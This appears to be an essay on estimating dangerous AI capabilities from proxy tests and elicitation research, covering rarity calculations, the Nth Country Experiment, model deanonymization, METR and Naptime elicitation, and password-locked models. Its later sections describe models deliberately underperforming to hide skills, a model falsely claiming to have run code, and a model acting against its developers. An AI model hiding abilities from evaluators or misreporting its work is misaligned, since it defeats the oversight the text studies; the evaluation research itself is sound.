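Suppose 95 out of 100 competent office workers could write an email that convincingly impersonates a colleague. A model that handles ordinary office writing as well as they do can very probably write such an email too, because hardly anyone who is good at office writing lacks this skill.

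Now suppose the target task is to take over a fully protected browser, and only 1 person in 10,000 can do it. In a group of a million people, 100 have the skill. If half the group would pass a test of ordinary reasoning, including all 100, then 1 in 5,000 of those who pass have the skill, which is twice the original rate but still very low.

To infer a skill this rare, an evaluator needs a success that is about equally rare, on a task that uses the same skills. Playing chess at a level that only 1 person in 10,000 may reach wouldn't be enough, because chess doesn't involve computer memory or browser defences. Exploiting a browser without its sandbox is better evidence, because it is rare among people and requires much of what the target task requires.

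### A calculation with two skills

An invented example shows how much rarity matters. Suppose a proxy skill and a target skill both follow a bell curve among people, with a correlation of 0.7. A person's level on the proxy is z standard deviations above average, and having the target skill means being at least t standard deviations above average on the target. The probability that this person has the target skill is

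P = 1 − Φ((t − 0.7z) / √(1 − 0.7²))

where Φ(x) is the share of a bell curve that lies below x.

Someone at the 99th percentile on the proxy has z = 2.33. Their expected level on the target is 0.7 × 2.33 = 1.63, which is only about the 95th percentile. People who are exceptional at one thing are usually less exceptional at another, even if the two are closely related. If only the top 0.01% of people have the target skill, the threshold t is 3.72, and few people whose expected level is 1.63 will reach it.

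| Level on the proxy | Chance of a target skill that the top 10% have | Chance of one that the top 1% have | Chance of one that the top 0.01% have |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unknown | 10% | 1% | 0.01% |
| Average | 4% | 0.06% | About 1 in 10 million |
| 99th percentile | 69% | 16% | 0.2% |
| Threshold of the top 0.01% | 97% | 65% | 6% |

A performance at the 99th percentile multiplies the odds by 17 to 20 in every column, so the evidence is about equally strong whether the target skill is common or rare. But the starting odds are very different, so the same performance makes a common skill likely (odds of 1 to 9, multiplied by 20) and leaves a rare one very unlikely (odds of 1 to 9,999, multiplied by 17).

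If the correlation between the proxy and the target skill is 0.7, even a person at the threshold of the top 0.01% on the proxy has only a 6% chance of having a target skill that is equally rare. With a correlation of 0.9, the chance would be 20%. The demonstration therefore has to use the same skills as the dangerous task, however impressive it is.

A proxy that correlates more strongly with the target skill can also lower the probability that a high scorer is among the very best at that skill. At a correlation of 0.9, someone at exactly the 99th percentile on the proxy has about a 0.01% chance of being in the top 0.01% on the target, the same as a person picked at random. The stronger correlation makes the estimate of their target skill more precise, and that estimate is well below the top 0.01%.

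The estimate changes if the test has a ceiling. Suppose everyone in the top 1% gets full marks, so the test can't separate the 99th percentile from the very best. At a correlation of 0.9, full marks would then mean about a 1% chance that the model has the skill, rather than 0.01%. An evaluator who reports "99th percentile" should therefore say whether the model scored at that level or got full marks.

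The calculation is least reliable for the rarest skills. A bell curve may describe most people's scores reasonably well and still be badly wrong about the top 1 in 10,000. Most people have also never tried to exploit a browser, so their ability is close to zero and doesn't vary smoothly around an average.

### Why a model is not a person picked at random

The table gives probabilities for people. An evaluator can't use it to convert a model's percentile into the chance that the model has the target skill, because both the starting odds and the correlation come from the human population.

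The starting odds for a person are low partly because few people ever study the subject. A model learns from text on thousands of subjects, so "1 in 10,000 people" is a poor estimate of the chance that it can do the task. Suppose an evaluator starts at 20% instead, because experts think one in five models at this general level could do the task. If the likelihood ratio of 17 still held, a success at the 99th percentile would raise the probability to 81%, compared with 0.2% for a person.

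But the likelihood ratio may not hold for models either. People's skills go together partly because of schooling, interests and general intelligence, but they also compete for time, since someone who spends ten years on virology can't spend those years on software. Models' skills go together for other reasons, such as size and training data, and models at the same general level can still have different strengths. In *ExpertCrowd-SWE* (2026), a test of programming in unfamiliar software, the scores of Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra across tasks correlated at only 0.42.

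An evaluator also can't assume that a model has a skill because nearly all people have it. *An Exam for Active Observers* (2026) tested six then-leading models on 85 visual problems, such as counting the separate regions in a picture. Three people averaged 96.1%. The best model, GPT-5.5, solved 10.6%, and Claude Fable 5 solved 3.5% despite its strong results in reasoning and programming. *Artificial Effort* (2026) found a similar pattern across 23 models on tasks that economists use to make people exert effort. The models averaged 100% on addition, which economists consider demanding, but did much worse at counting the zeros in an image.

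Physical work has the same problem. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026) cites Stanford's AI Index for 2026, which reports that robots succeed at only 12% of real household tasks.

Human difficulty still has some value as a guide. *OSWorld 2.0* (2026) measured it by how long people need for tasks on a computer, and compared it with the average scores of five models:

- Of the tasks that take people more than two hours, 76.3% were also hard for the models.
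- Of the tasks that take people less than half an hour, 44.4% were hard for the models and only 11.1% were easy.

On these tasks, human difficulty predicted the models' failures better than their successes. Even so, it didn't predict failures reliably, since 23.7% of the tasks that were hard for people weren't hard for the models. The results come from work on a screen, so they may not apply to tasks that mostly involve recalling facts or writing.

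An evaluator can usually test a common skill directly. If the target task includes reading a gauge in a photograph, a safe test of that skill is easy to run, and the result is better evidence about the model than the fact that any adult could do it. If a skill is rare, the evaluator should find out why before deciding what the rarity implies for a model.

### Why few people have a skill

A skill can be rare because most people would fail at it however long they tried. This kind of rarity is some evidence that the skill will be difficult for a model too, although a model may do it differently. Chess programs beat the best players by examining far more positions than a person can, without having to copy a grandmaster's intuition.

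Some skills take long practice but no exceptional talent. Few people become interpreters between Finnish and Korean, mainly because it takes years and there is little demand. If a model was trained on enough examples, the number of interpreters is a poor guide to how hard interpreting is for it.

Tacit knowledge is know-how that people learn by doing, often beside someone more experienced, and seldom write down. An experienced biologist may recognise unhealthy cells at a glance and be unable to explain how. A model trained on text has less chance to learn this than a person in the laboratory, so when a skill is rare because it is tacit, the model may face a real obstacle too. The obstacle is only partial, because experts do describe some of their know-how when asked, which is how the Virology Capabilities Test came to include questions about practical laboratory problems.

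Secrecy keeps a skill rare by hiding information that others would need. How much the secrecy matters depends on whether an outsider could work out that information.

People may also lack a motive to use a skill. Anyone can try to identify the owner of an anonymous internet account by reading the posts, noting clues and searching for a match, but this takes hours and people seldom have a reason to do it. In *Large-scale online deanonymization with LLMs*, Lermen, Swanson and colleagues (2026) gave this job to AI agents that could search the web. The agents worked from summaries of posts by 338 users of Hacker News, a technology forum. These users had linked to their own LinkedIn profiles, but the researchers removed identifying details from the summaries. The agents correctly identified 226 of the users (67%), and when they named somebody, they were right 90% of the time. The cost was $1 to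 $4 per person.

Lermen and colleagues point out that a skilled investigator would recognise the same clues, and that the models mainly make the work cheaper. They also warn that people who link to their real names are easier to identify than most anonymous users, so the 67% is probably too high for the average account. Still, an evaluator who relied on how rarely people do the task would have badly overestimated its difficulty.

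### The Nth Country Experiment

The best way to tell whether a skill is rare because it is difficult, rather than for other reasons, is to give capable outsiders time and a reason to try it. In the 1960s, the American weapons laboratory at Livermore did this for nuclear weapons. Karnofsky cites the experiment as a model for testing AI, but it also tested whether a rare achievement was as difficult as its rarity suggested.

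The Nth Country Experiment began in the spring of 1964, when only the United States, the Soviet Union, Britain and France had tested a nuclear weapon. American officials wanted to know how easily another country, the "Nth country", could join them. According to the National Security Archive (2025), a research group that obtains and publishes government records, the Livermore laboratory chose two physicists who had recently finished their PhDs, and a third joined a year later. They had to design a credible weapon using only unclassified sources.

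To avoid helping the physicists by accident, the laboratory let them communicate with the supervising committee only in writing, since they might have learned from a raised eyebrow that they were on the right track. They could submit calculations to the laboratory's computers. They chose the harder of two known approaches, partly because it was more interesting.

Livermore expected the experiment to take a year, but it took about three. A State Department announcement described the result as a workable design by three young physicists working part-time. James Frank, who edited the laboratory's report, told officials that the experiment had been a success. One of the physicists later recalled Frank telling them that their weapon would have produced an explosion of the same order of magnitude as the one at Hiroshima.

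In *Re-examining the The Nth Country Experiment (1967)*, historian Alex Wellerstein (2012) concludes that there is no evidence that the physicists' design was a success, though it may not have been a failure. He notes that government censors removed the parts of the report that would show whether the design worked. In what remains, two Livermore reviewers write that the laboratory's own calculations disagreed with some of the physicists' figures, and that the physicists' confidence in the size of the explosion seemed unwarranted.

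He wrote this before the National Security Archive published the additional records in 2025. Those records show more clearly that officials at the time considered the experiment a success, but the technical evidence is still secret. Frank was also describing his own laboratory's project. We can reasonably conclude that the physicists got much further than the number of nuclear powers would have suggested, but it is uncertain whether their weapon would have performed as they predicted.

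Making a weapon also takes more than designing it. According to the physicists' report, facilities to produce the nuclear material would have cost about $60 million at the time, and running them would have required several hundred people. The National Security Archive still regards access to the material as the biggest barrier to the spread of nuclear weapons. The small number of nuclear powers therefore reflected cost, materials and political decisions as well as the difficulty of the design, and an evaluator who attributed it entirely to the design would have overestimated how hard the design was.

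However, when asked whether any three physicists could have done it, Frank suggested that they couldn't, because the participants were in the top quarter of Americans with physics PhDs. The participants also knew that a bomb was possible, which the scientists of the wartime programme had not known, and could draw on two decades of published research. The experiment shows that highly trained people could make up for much of what secrecy had hidden, but not that a beginner could have done the same or that written information can replace all tacit knowledge.

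An evaluator can test whether a rare skill is hard by seeing whether capable people from a neighbouring field can learn to do a safe equivalent in a few months. If they can, the skill is probably rare for some reason other than difficulty, and the evaluator should start with a higher estimate of the chance that a generally competent model can do the task. If they fail despite trying hard, the evaluator should find out where they got stuck, because a model may have trouble at the same point.

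### How rare skills appear in training data

A model's ability at a skill depends less on how many people have the skill than on how much they have written about it. A few thousand specialists who publish detailed papers and argue on public forums may leave more useful text than millions of people who do something every day without describing it. For example, few people have written down how their fingers adjust when a shoelace slips, though nearly everyone can tie one.

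A model also learns more from worked examples that explain mistakes and how someone corrected them than from articles that only report an attack. Security researchers often publish detailed accounts of software flaws after they have been fixed, so a model can learn a lot about a skill that few people have. AI developers can also let a model practise on programs and have a computer check the result, which makes the model less dependent on human examples. Biological experiments that take weeks allow much less of this practice.

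*Frontier models need only one text* (Desai, Bölöni-Turgut and colleagues, 2026) provides some evidence of how performance changes with exposure. The researchers gave models a single text and asked who wrote it, with no list of candidates and no web access. They couldn't count how often each author appeared in the training data, because developers don't publish it, so they asked each model how familiar the author's name was.

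Claude Opus 5.5 correctly named the author of 92% of stories by writers it rated as well known to it, 20% of stories by writers it rated as moderately familiar, and none of the 91 stories by unknown writers. A general test of literary knowledge couldn't have shown which authors the model would recognise. A model might similarly have detailed knowledge of one laboratory technique needed for a dangerous task and almost none of another that looks just as specialised to an outsider.

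The same study suggests that quick tests underestimate how well a model can do on rare subjects. More time to reason raised Claude Fable 5.2's accuracy at identifying Reddit users it rated as very familiar only from 88% to 89%. For users it rated as only a little familiar, accuracy rose from 8% to 38%.

An evaluator could ask a model how familiar it is with a technique before deciding what to test. But the finding is about people's names and may not hold for procedures, or for a model that has a reason to hide what it knows.

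### Skills that are rare in people and easy for models

Models are good at identifying authors from their writing, a skill few people have. An editor may recognise the prose of a few colleagues, but nobody has read enough to pick out one author from everyone who has published online.

In The Argument's *I can never talk to an AI anonymously again*, journalist Kelsey Piper describes coming across the ability while trying out a new model. She gave 125 words from an unpublished political column to Claude Opus 4.7, which named her as the author. It also named her from a school progress report, a film review and a college application essay she had written 15 years earlier. It needed about 500 words to identify her from a fantasy novel. ChatGPT and Gemini guessed other writers for the column, and the previous version of Claude had guessed wrong on the film review.

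Piper's tests were informal and had no comparison group of other well-known writers. One reader objected that the model might have learned to name her because she is known for playing this guessing game with AI systems. According to Semafor's *AI tools are making online anonymity increasingly difficult* (2026), Tom Chivers repeated the test with a passage from his own 2019 book. The book could have been in the model's training data, so the model might have recognised the passage rather than the style.

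Desai and colleagues rule out most of these explanations. They tested Claude Fable 5.2 on about 15,000 anonymous reviews of papers for a 2020 machine-learning conference. The model named the reviewer for 55% of the reviews, though neither the reviews nor the reviewers' identities had ever been public. On texts published after its training data ended, it named the reviewer for 78% of *Nature* journal reviews and the username for 69% of comments by very active Reddit users. Random guessing would almost never succeed, so these results are strong evidence that the model has the capability.

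The ability is still limited to people the model learned about in training. Opus 4.7 couldn't identify Piper's friends who had published little under their own names, though it sometimes named other members of their social circle. The results also don't show how much a model relies on style and how much on the subject of the text. For example, a reviewer who asks about an obscure method gives a clue through the subject alone. Piper thought the models' explanations were often nonsense, so an evaluator shouldn't rely on them to settle the question.

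An evaluator who treated the model as a person picked at random would have put the probability that it had this skill close to zero, however well it did on ordinary tests. But the skill is rare in people because they can't read and remember enough text, which limits models less.

A skill that is rare in people can also follow general ability closely in models. In a related task, models had to judge whether a person or an AI had written a text, and which of them had supplied the ideas. GPT-4o got both answers right for 27% of documents in 2024, while the leading models of late 2026 got both right for 91%. Across 61 models, accuracy correlated at 0.94 with the Epoch Capabilities Index, so the index would have predicted this unusual skill well.

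This makes it risky to list dangerous capabilities only by asking what human experts can do. A model might cause the same harm by a method no expert would choose, because the method depends on remembering millions of documents or trying thousands of variations. Evaluators can look for such methods by watching how people use models in open-ended work, then design controlled tests for anything surprising. Piper found the ability this way, using drafts she happened to have.

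### How a percentile depends on the comparison group

An evaluator has to know who else took a test before using a percentile from it in such an argument. A well-known dispute about GPT-4, a model from 2023, shows how much a percentile can depend on the other test takers.

When OpenAI launched GPT-4, it reported that the model had scored around the 90th percentile on the Uniform Bar Exam, which many American states use to license lawyers. Martínez (2024), in *Re-evaluating GPT-4's bar exam performance*, found that OpenAI hadn't documented how it calculated the percentile. The figure was close to the percentile that GPT-4's score of 298 out of 400 corresponded to on charts from the February exam in Illinois. Most people who take the exam in February have already failed it in July, and repeat candidates tend to score lower.

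Martínez compared the same score with three other groups. His estimates of the percentile were:

| Comparison group | Whole exam | Multiple choice | Essays |
|---|---|---|---|
| People who took the exam in July | 68th | 86th | 48th |
| People taking it for the first time | 62nd | 79th | 42nd |
| People who passed | 45th | 69th | 15th |

The abstract of his paper puts GPT-4 at the 48th percentile of people who passed, instead of the 45th. Either way, the same answers used in every other comparison put GPT-4 slightly below the middle of this group. It was far below the middle on essays, which are closer to a lawyer's daily work than multiple-choice questions.

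These estimates also have weaknesses. For the second and third groups, Martínez assumed scores follow a bell curve, because the organisation that writes the exam doesn't publish percentiles. He reproduced the multiple-choice score but questioned how the original graders had marked the essays, so the total of 298 may also be wrong. Today's models are far more capable than GPT-4, so the case is now useful only for what it shows about percentiles.

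The rarity of a skill depends on the comparison group. Only 1 in 10,000 adults may have a laboratory skill that 1 in 10 virologists has. If evaluators compare a model with virologists on the proxy task, they should also use the share of virologists who can do the target task. Mixing the two groups would make the two-skill calculation meaningless.

Experts in the comparison group may not do their best if they receive a flat fee for a long and tedious test, and a specialist in one family of viruses may do badly on questions about another. Beating such a group shows less than the word "expert" suggests. A useful report describes how the evaluators chose the experts, what they paid them, how much time the experts had and whether the experts could use the internet.

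Percentiles stop being informative once a model does as well as the best people. Manheim's *We Can't Always Measure Superhuman Capability* uses chess to explain why. In 1970, grandmasters could measure a chess program's progress by judging its moves. By the late 1990s this no longer worked, because a move that a grandmaster considered wrong might be the better one. Researchers could still rank programs by having them play each other. Evaluators may have no such contest for advice on a laboratory problem, and experts could mark a better answer as a mistake. If evaluators can check an outcome, such as whether the experiment then worked, they don't have to rely on the experts' opinion.

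### Rarity and the stakes

Rarity affects two judgements that are easy to confuse, namely how likely a model is to have a skill and how much would change if it did. A skill can be rare enough that a model with it would be dangerous, without that rarity being a reason to think a model has it.

Karnofsky makes the argument about stakes for chemical and biological weapons. Only a small percentage of people have the expertise to develop a particular weapon, and even fewer of them want to use it. If a model could advise people as well as an expert can, anyone with access to it would in effect have that expertise, and a terrorist would no longer need to be a specialist or recruit one.

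Suppose that in a population of 100 million, 1 person in 100,000 has a dangerous skill, and 1 in 10,000 of those people intends to use it to cause great harm. The expected number of people with both is

100,000,000 × 1/100,000 × 1/10,000 = 0.1

If a model raises the share of people with the skill to 1 in 1,000, the expected number becomes

100,000,000 × 1/1,000 × 1/10,000 = 10

If a population contains an average of 0.1 people with the skill, there is about a 10% chance that it contains at least one, whereas an average of 10 makes this almost certain. If half the population already had the skill, a model could at most double the number of people who have it.

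The calculation assumes that the model gives people the skill. An evaluator who thought there was a 5% chance of this would expect about 0.6 people with both skill and intent, six times as many as before. A developer may therefore have good reason to take precautions against a capability the model probably lacks, but the 5% has to come from evidence about the model, because raising it on account of how severe the harm would be counts the severity twice.

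Estimates of the first factor are uncertain. In an earlier piece for the Carnegie Endowment, Karnofsky cites congressional testimony that about 30,000 people could assemble any influenza virus whose genetic sequence is public. That is roughly 1 in 270,000 people worldwide. The testimony came from someone relatively worried about the risk, and Karnofsky notes that others might give a lower number. Someone who can produce a virus also may not be able to carry out an attack with it.

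The assumption that skill and intent are independent is weaker still. It implies that 1 in 10,000 of today's specialists intends harm, as does the same share of people who gain the skill from a model. But specialists have spent years in a profession, with colleagues who might notice something wrong and careers they would lose. If only 1 in 100,000 of them intended harm, the starting figure would be 0.01 instead of 0.1, and the model would make a much larger relative difference.

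People with the intent may also try to acquire the skill. For example, the Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo put great effort and money into chemical and biological weapons. Karnofsky describes its projects as ultimately unsuccessful. The group did kill people with nerve gas on the Tokyo subway in 1995, so he must mean that the projects fell short of the mass killing it wanted. Its difficulties suggest that motivation and money don't guarantee skill, and that a good adviser might have made more difference to this group than to people with no interest in weapons.

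This selection could make the estimate of 10 far too low. If 1 in 10,000 of the whole population has the intent, that is 10,000 people. The calculation assumes that the model helps them no more often than anyone else, but they are the people most likely to ask it for help. If it gave the skill to 1% of them, 100 people would have both skill and intent.

Other considerations lower the estimate. People who want to cause mass harm may lack the patience to follow months of instructions, and those who have it still need materials and a way to avoid detection. Karnofsky himself notes that tighter controls on materials and DNA synthesis could stop people who had learned enough from a model. An evaluator should therefore give separate estimates for people who already have the skill and people who would gain it from the model, and show how the result changes if the share of each group that intends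 harm is ten times higher or lower.

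## What a failed test shows

In the browser example, the evaluator put the probability that a new model could take over a protected browser at 10%, and expected 90% of capable models and 30% of the others to write a good patch. If the model fails to write one, the likelihood ratio is 10/70, or one seventh, because 10% of capable models and 70% of the others would fail. The odds drop from 1:9 to 1:63, and the probability from 10% to 1.6%.

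Failing the exploit test would lower the probability a little less, to 2.3%, because 20% of capable models fail it. Passing the patch test was weak evidence of the capability, but failing it is stronger evidence of inability than failing the harder exploit test.

These figures assume sound elicitation. Now suppose there is a 40% chance that something about the patch test would have made a capable model fail regardless, such as a missing tool or a time limit that was too short. A capable model then fails with probability

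0.40 + 0.60 × 0.10 = 46%

The likelihood ratio becomes 46/70, so the failure lowers the probability only from 10% to 6.8%. If the fault would also have stopped incapable models that can write patches, 82% of incapable models would fail, and the probability would drop to 5.9%.

A better proxy task can't make up for poor elicitation. Even if every capable model would pass a fair version of the patch test, a 40% chance that the test was unfair would leave a probability of about 6% that a model that failed is capable. Cutting that chance to 10% would lower the probability to 2.9%, even with the original proxy.

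More tests may not help either if the same fault could affect them all. Suppose an evaluator sets ten patching exercises, there is a 40% chance of a fault that makes any model fail all ten, and the results are otherwise independent. A capable model would fail all ten about 40% of the time, and an incapable one about 42% of the time. Ten failures would leave the probability that the model is capable at 9.6%, so they are weaker evidence of incapability than one failure. Without the fault, even an incapable model would almost always write at least one good patch, so ten failures suggest that the test is faulty.

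### Sorting failures by their cause

METR has a procedure for finding such faults. The evaluator divides the tasks into a practice set and a final set, trains the model to follow instructions and use tools, and gives it a command line, room to reason and a way to keep track of long tasks. The evaluator then reads the records of failed runs on the practice set, works out why the model failed, and tries to remove the most important causes. The evaluator repeats this until they have dealt with every major cause, or have dealt with the five biggest and new ones keep appearing. The model attempts the final set only after this.

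The procedure treats a failure on the final set differently depending on its cause:

| Cause | Example | What the evaluator does |
|---|---|---|
| Spurious bottleneck | A bug in the software around the model cuts off part of the instructions | Fixes the bug and runs the task again, repairs the run and continues it, or counts it as a success |
| Real bottleneck | The model reasons wrongly about a difficult technical concept | Tries to improve the model on the practice set, but lets failures on the final set stand |
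| Trade-off | The model checks every step so carefully that it runs out of its budget | Either repairs the failure as if it were spurious, or looks for a reasonable fix on the practice set and lets the remaining failures stand |

A *spurious bottleneck* can greatly change a score but has little to do with the model's underlying skill, and the same small fix works on almost any task. A *real bottleneck* has no obvious fix. A *trade-off* is easy to fix on one task, but the fix may make the model worse at others. For instance, telling the overcautious model to hurry would save that run but might cause careless mistakes elsewhere.

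An attentive person with no expertise in the subject should be able to spot a spurious failure caused by the model's habits. The errors behind such failures also tend to be in the same direction. A model that always underestimates how hard tasks are has a habit that a little training could correct. If it underestimates some tasks and overestimates others, it probably judges difficulty badly, which METR would treat as a real bottleneck.

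The procedure is designed to overestimate the model rather than underestimate it. Counting a run affected by a bug as a success assumes that the model would have done everything else correctly, so it is better to run the task again where possible. METR also warns evaluators against choosing which runs to repeat in a way that lowers the score, since a company could do this to make a dangerous model look safe.

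METR describes the recommendations as informed guesses and has not confirmed by experiment that the three types behave as it expects. Classifying a failure also depends on what evaluators know, so one that looks like a real bottleneck today may turn out to be spurious once someone builds a better tool. METR therefore suggests having evaluators declare that they know of no easy way to improve the result dramatically, then having another team try to prove them wrong.

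### Better tools and larger budgets

Google's Project Naptime is a well-known case of a second team doing this. In 2024 Meta published the CyberSecEval 2 security tests and concluded that then-current language models were unlikely to disrupt cyber attack and defence. Glazunov and Brand (2024), of Google's Project Zero security team, thought the tests made the work unrealistically hard. A model received a whole source file and had to reply with a single input for the program, without writing out any reasoning or trying the input first.

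Glazunov and Brand gave models a tool for browsing the code, a Python interpreter, a debugger for watching the program run, and an automatic check of whether an attempt had worked. Each attempt could take up to 16 steps. The table shows average scores on buffer overflow exercises, in which a program writes more data into a block of memory than the block can hold. A complete solution scores 1 and a partial one can score 0.5.

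| Model | Meta's paper | Google's repeat of Meta's test | The same, best of 20 attempts | Naptime, one attempt | Naptime, best of ten |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 Turbo | 0.05 | 0.02 | 0.20 | 0.71 | 1.00 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 0.02 | 0.01 | 0.19 | 0.04 | 0.12 |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | Not tested | 0.00 | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.14 |

All the tests used GPT-4 Turbo, so the gain from a few per cent to 71% came from the tools and the chance to use them. Repeating Meta's test wouldn't have revealed the skill, because Google got only partial solutions that way, even with 20 attempts. An evaluator who only added more attempts would have become more confident, wrongly, that the model lacked the skill.

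GPT-3.5 Turbo gained little from Naptime, possibly because of an omission in the prompt rather than a lack of skill. The project's whole purpose was better elicitation, but Glazunov and Brand noticed that they, like Meta, had never told the models that the task required exploiting a flaw. When they added this in one sentence, Gemini 1.5 Flash's best-of-20 score rose from 0.26 to 0.72, and they expected a similar gain for GPT-3.5 Turbo. By METR's definitions, the omission was a spurious bottleneck.

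The researchers also found that another set of exercises overstated models' abilities, because models could crash some programs in an unintended way that was much easier than the intended one. Removing the easier way reduced GPT-4 Turbo's best score with Naptime from 0.76 to 0.55. The researchers considered all these exercises far easier than real security research, where there is no guarantee of a flaw to find.

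Models have improved a great deal since then, but they can still score low because of the test's limits. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues at AISI, 2026) examines how scores on seven benchmarks change when a model can use more tokens on each task. The models tested were released between April 2025 and April 2026. Raising the limit from 1 million to 10 million tokens added an average of 11.7 percentage points on FrontierMath, a set of difficult mathematics problems, though this result comes from just 12 problems and the gain varied widely between models. Raising the limit from about 16 million to 30 million added only 0.3 points on SWE-Bench Pro, a test of software engineering.

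AISI tested ten models on a set of 71 hacking puzzles, and all ten were still improving when they reached the limit of 50 million tokens. A model counted as still improving if its score rose by at least one percentage point for each tenfold increase in tokens, so some of the remaining gains may be small. Even so, the scores at that limit don't measure the most the models can do.

A flat curve is better evidence of a limit, but McFadyen and colleagues caution that a time limit or poor management of the model's memory can also flatten it. They found that newer models generally reach higher scores with large budgets, solving harder tasks and solving them more reliably. An evaluator who keeps an old budget so that scores remain comparable across generations may therefore underestimate each new model by more than the last.

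Feedback also affects how well a model does. On Humanity's Last Exam, a set of expert-level questions, letting models submit further answers raised their scores by 25.2 points when they were told whether each answer was right, and by 9.3 when they weren't. An evaluator should give the model the feedback it would get in the target task. An intruder can usually see whether an exploit worked, so withholding this from the model would make a failure less informative. Someone planning a long biological experiment has no one to confirm each guess, so telling the model which guesses were right would give it too much help.

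### Models with a hidden skill

In an ordinary test, nobody knows how much skill the evaluators failed to bring out. Greenblatt, Roger and colleagues (2024), in *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models*, avoided this problem by deliberately hiding a skill. They trained models to answer well when the prompt contained a password and to imitate a much weaker model when it didn't. For coding, a model with about 7 billion parameters imitated one with about 1 billion. They then tried to recover the skill without the password and compared the model's score with its score when given the password.

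The main tasks were writing code, explaining mistakes in code, solving mathematics problems and answering multiple-choice questions.

| Method | What the evaluator needs | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Worked examples in the prompt, simple tricks and guesses at the password | No further training | No improvement, except with prompts very close to the real password |
| Training on good answers | Sometimes a single good answer, or a few hundred for multiple-choice questions | Nearly full recovery, except for explaining mistakes in code |
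| Training on a weaker model's answers | Many mediocre answers | Partial recovery, often well short of the full skill |
| Reinforcement learning, which rewards the model's own correct answers | A way to mark answers | Recovery of most of the skill in coding and explaining mistakes, if the model's first answers were good enough |

The results suggest that training works better than prompting when there are good answers to train on. For the tasks with long answers, training on 512 examples did little better than training on four. Explaining mistakes was an exception, probably because the model couldn't imitate the reference explanations well. When Greenblatt and colleagues trained on the kind of answers the locked model had learned to give with its password, they recovered nearly all of the locked ability on that task too.

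Reinforcement learning failed when the locked model did the task too poorly to produce many answers worth rewarding. This happened in mathematics when the model imitated the weak 1-billion-parameter model. In one method, the researchers generated 640 answers per round and trained on the best 64. If only 1 answer in 1,000 were correct, more than half the rounds would contain no correct answer to reinforce, even if the model had the skill.

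For a dangerous task, good examples may be the hardest thing to obtain. Evaluators can write solutions to security exercises that people already know how to solve, but they can't demonstrate an attack that no one has thought of. Using answers from an older model, as Anthropic did when it tested Claude 3 for dangerous skills, doesn't solve the problem. Greenblatt and colleagues think their results with weaker answers reduce what such a test can show.

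Training on one subject usually recovered the skill in others, even when each subject had its own password. But training on subjects that the researchers hadn't used to create the lock was not very effective. This is discouraging for an evaluator who can train a model only on safe tasks and hopes to recover a hidden skill on dangerous ones.

The locks were also artificial. To build them, the researchers trained models to perform well with the password, so the hidden skill may have been easier to recover than an unused skill in an ordinary model. In a simpler experiment with very small models, those locked from the start of training needed two to four times as many examples to recover as those locked later. Models might also underperform deliberately in a test, and success against artificial locks doesn't show that the same methods would work in that case.

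Training can also create the opposite problem by teaching the model a skill it didn't have. The amount of training needed may help show whether the skill was already there. Greenblatt and colleagues' models often recovered most of a hidden skill from one example. The small models that O'Brien and colleagues trained without hazardous biology texts still had gaps after further training on about 300 million tokens on the subject. The comparison is rough because the first case involves skills such as coding and the second involves facts.

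Later work has turned this idea into a test for tendencies rather than skills. In *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning*, Kane, Jiao and colleagues (2026) trained models on examples of an unwanted behaviour but let the training change only a small part of the parameters it would normally adjust. They expected a model that already had the behaviour to pick it up more easily. Their work follows Donoway and colleagues (2025), who formally distinguished bringing out a capability from teaching one.

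The model Qwen3.6-35B-A3B sometimes claims to have run code that it hasn't, but only a large search by other researchers had found prompts that trigger this. The same search found no prompts that made the model lash out or recommend hard drugs. When Kane and colleagues trained 5% of the adjustable parameters, the model reached 64% of its fully trained score for the false claims and 0% for the other two behaviours. When they trained all the parameters, the model learned all three.

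An evaluator who retrains a model as heavily as possible may therefore be unable to tell whether the model already had the skill. This matters mainly when attackers can only send the model prompts. Kane and colleagues haven't shown that their method works for skills, or compared it with other methods in a realistic audit.

### Whether tests can set an upper limit

Barnett and Thiergart argue that no amount of testing can establish the most a model could do, because evaluators have no principled way to tell whether they have brought out its best performance. More training, better tools or a new way of using the model might turn a failure into a success, as happened with Naptime. A model might also learn the missing part of a skill during the task, from material in its prompt. They conclude that a failure on its own isn't strong evidence of inability.

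They are right that a failed test can't prove inability, but it can still be useful evidence if the evaluator has good reason to trust the elicitation. In the patch example, a failure reduces the probability that the model has the capability by a factor of six when the elicitation is sound, and by about a third when there is a 40% chance that the elicitation has a serious fault. The practical disagreement is about how small evaluators can make that chance, and for whom.

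To assess misuse risk, evaluators only need to know what the likely attackers could get the model to do, not everything it could do under ideal conditions. Redwood Research calls testing for this "human-bounding elicitation". If a red team more capable than the attackers tries hard and fails to get the model to do a dangerous task, the attackers will probably fail too.

Barnett and Thiergart accept this argument in principle, though they think current tests fall well short of what it requires. Evaluators can have advantages that ordinary customers lack, such as a version of the model without safety training and permission to retrain it for the dangerous task. They can also read the same published research as attackers. If a model is no better than a human expert, a skilled attacker may find it easier to do the task themselves than to spend months improving the model.

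The argument is strongest when the model stays on its developer's servers and the attackers have modest resources. It fails or needs much more support in several other cases.

If a developer publishes a model or someone steals it, other people can retrain it, and better ways to improve it may appear after evaluators have tested it. *AI4AI at Test-Time* (2026) reports 72 runs in which stronger models built supporting software for weaker ones and produced large gains on tests of reasoning about other people's beliefs. Some failures remained, especially in problems with many layers of belief and deception. But an attacker could use a newer model to improve an old one, so a model that failed a test in the year of its release may later pass it.

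States are a problem even if the model stays on the developer's servers, because the skills of state attackers are secret. Barnett and Thiergart also cite experts who believe that a determined state could steal a leading model.

The number of attackers matters as well as their skill. Suppose each attacker has a 1 in 1,000 chance of finding a technique that the evaluators missed. If their chances are independent, the chance that at least one attacker finds it is about 10% with 100 attackers and nearly 100% with 10,000. Real attackers copy one another, so they explore fewer ideas than this assumes, but one discovery can also spread to all of them. Evaluators therefore have to outperform the attackers as a group.

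Testers can also elicit a model's best performance on the wrong task. A failed test is evidence only about the methods of attack it is relevant to. A team that fails to make a model write browser exploits, despite trying hard, learns little about whether the model could trick an administrator into handing over a password.

The reply doesn't apply when the concern is a model acting on its own against its developers' wishes. In that case there is no human attacker whose skill sets the standard, and the model might use an ability that no person has managed to bring out.

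### How reviewers weighed the failures of Gemini 2.5 Pro

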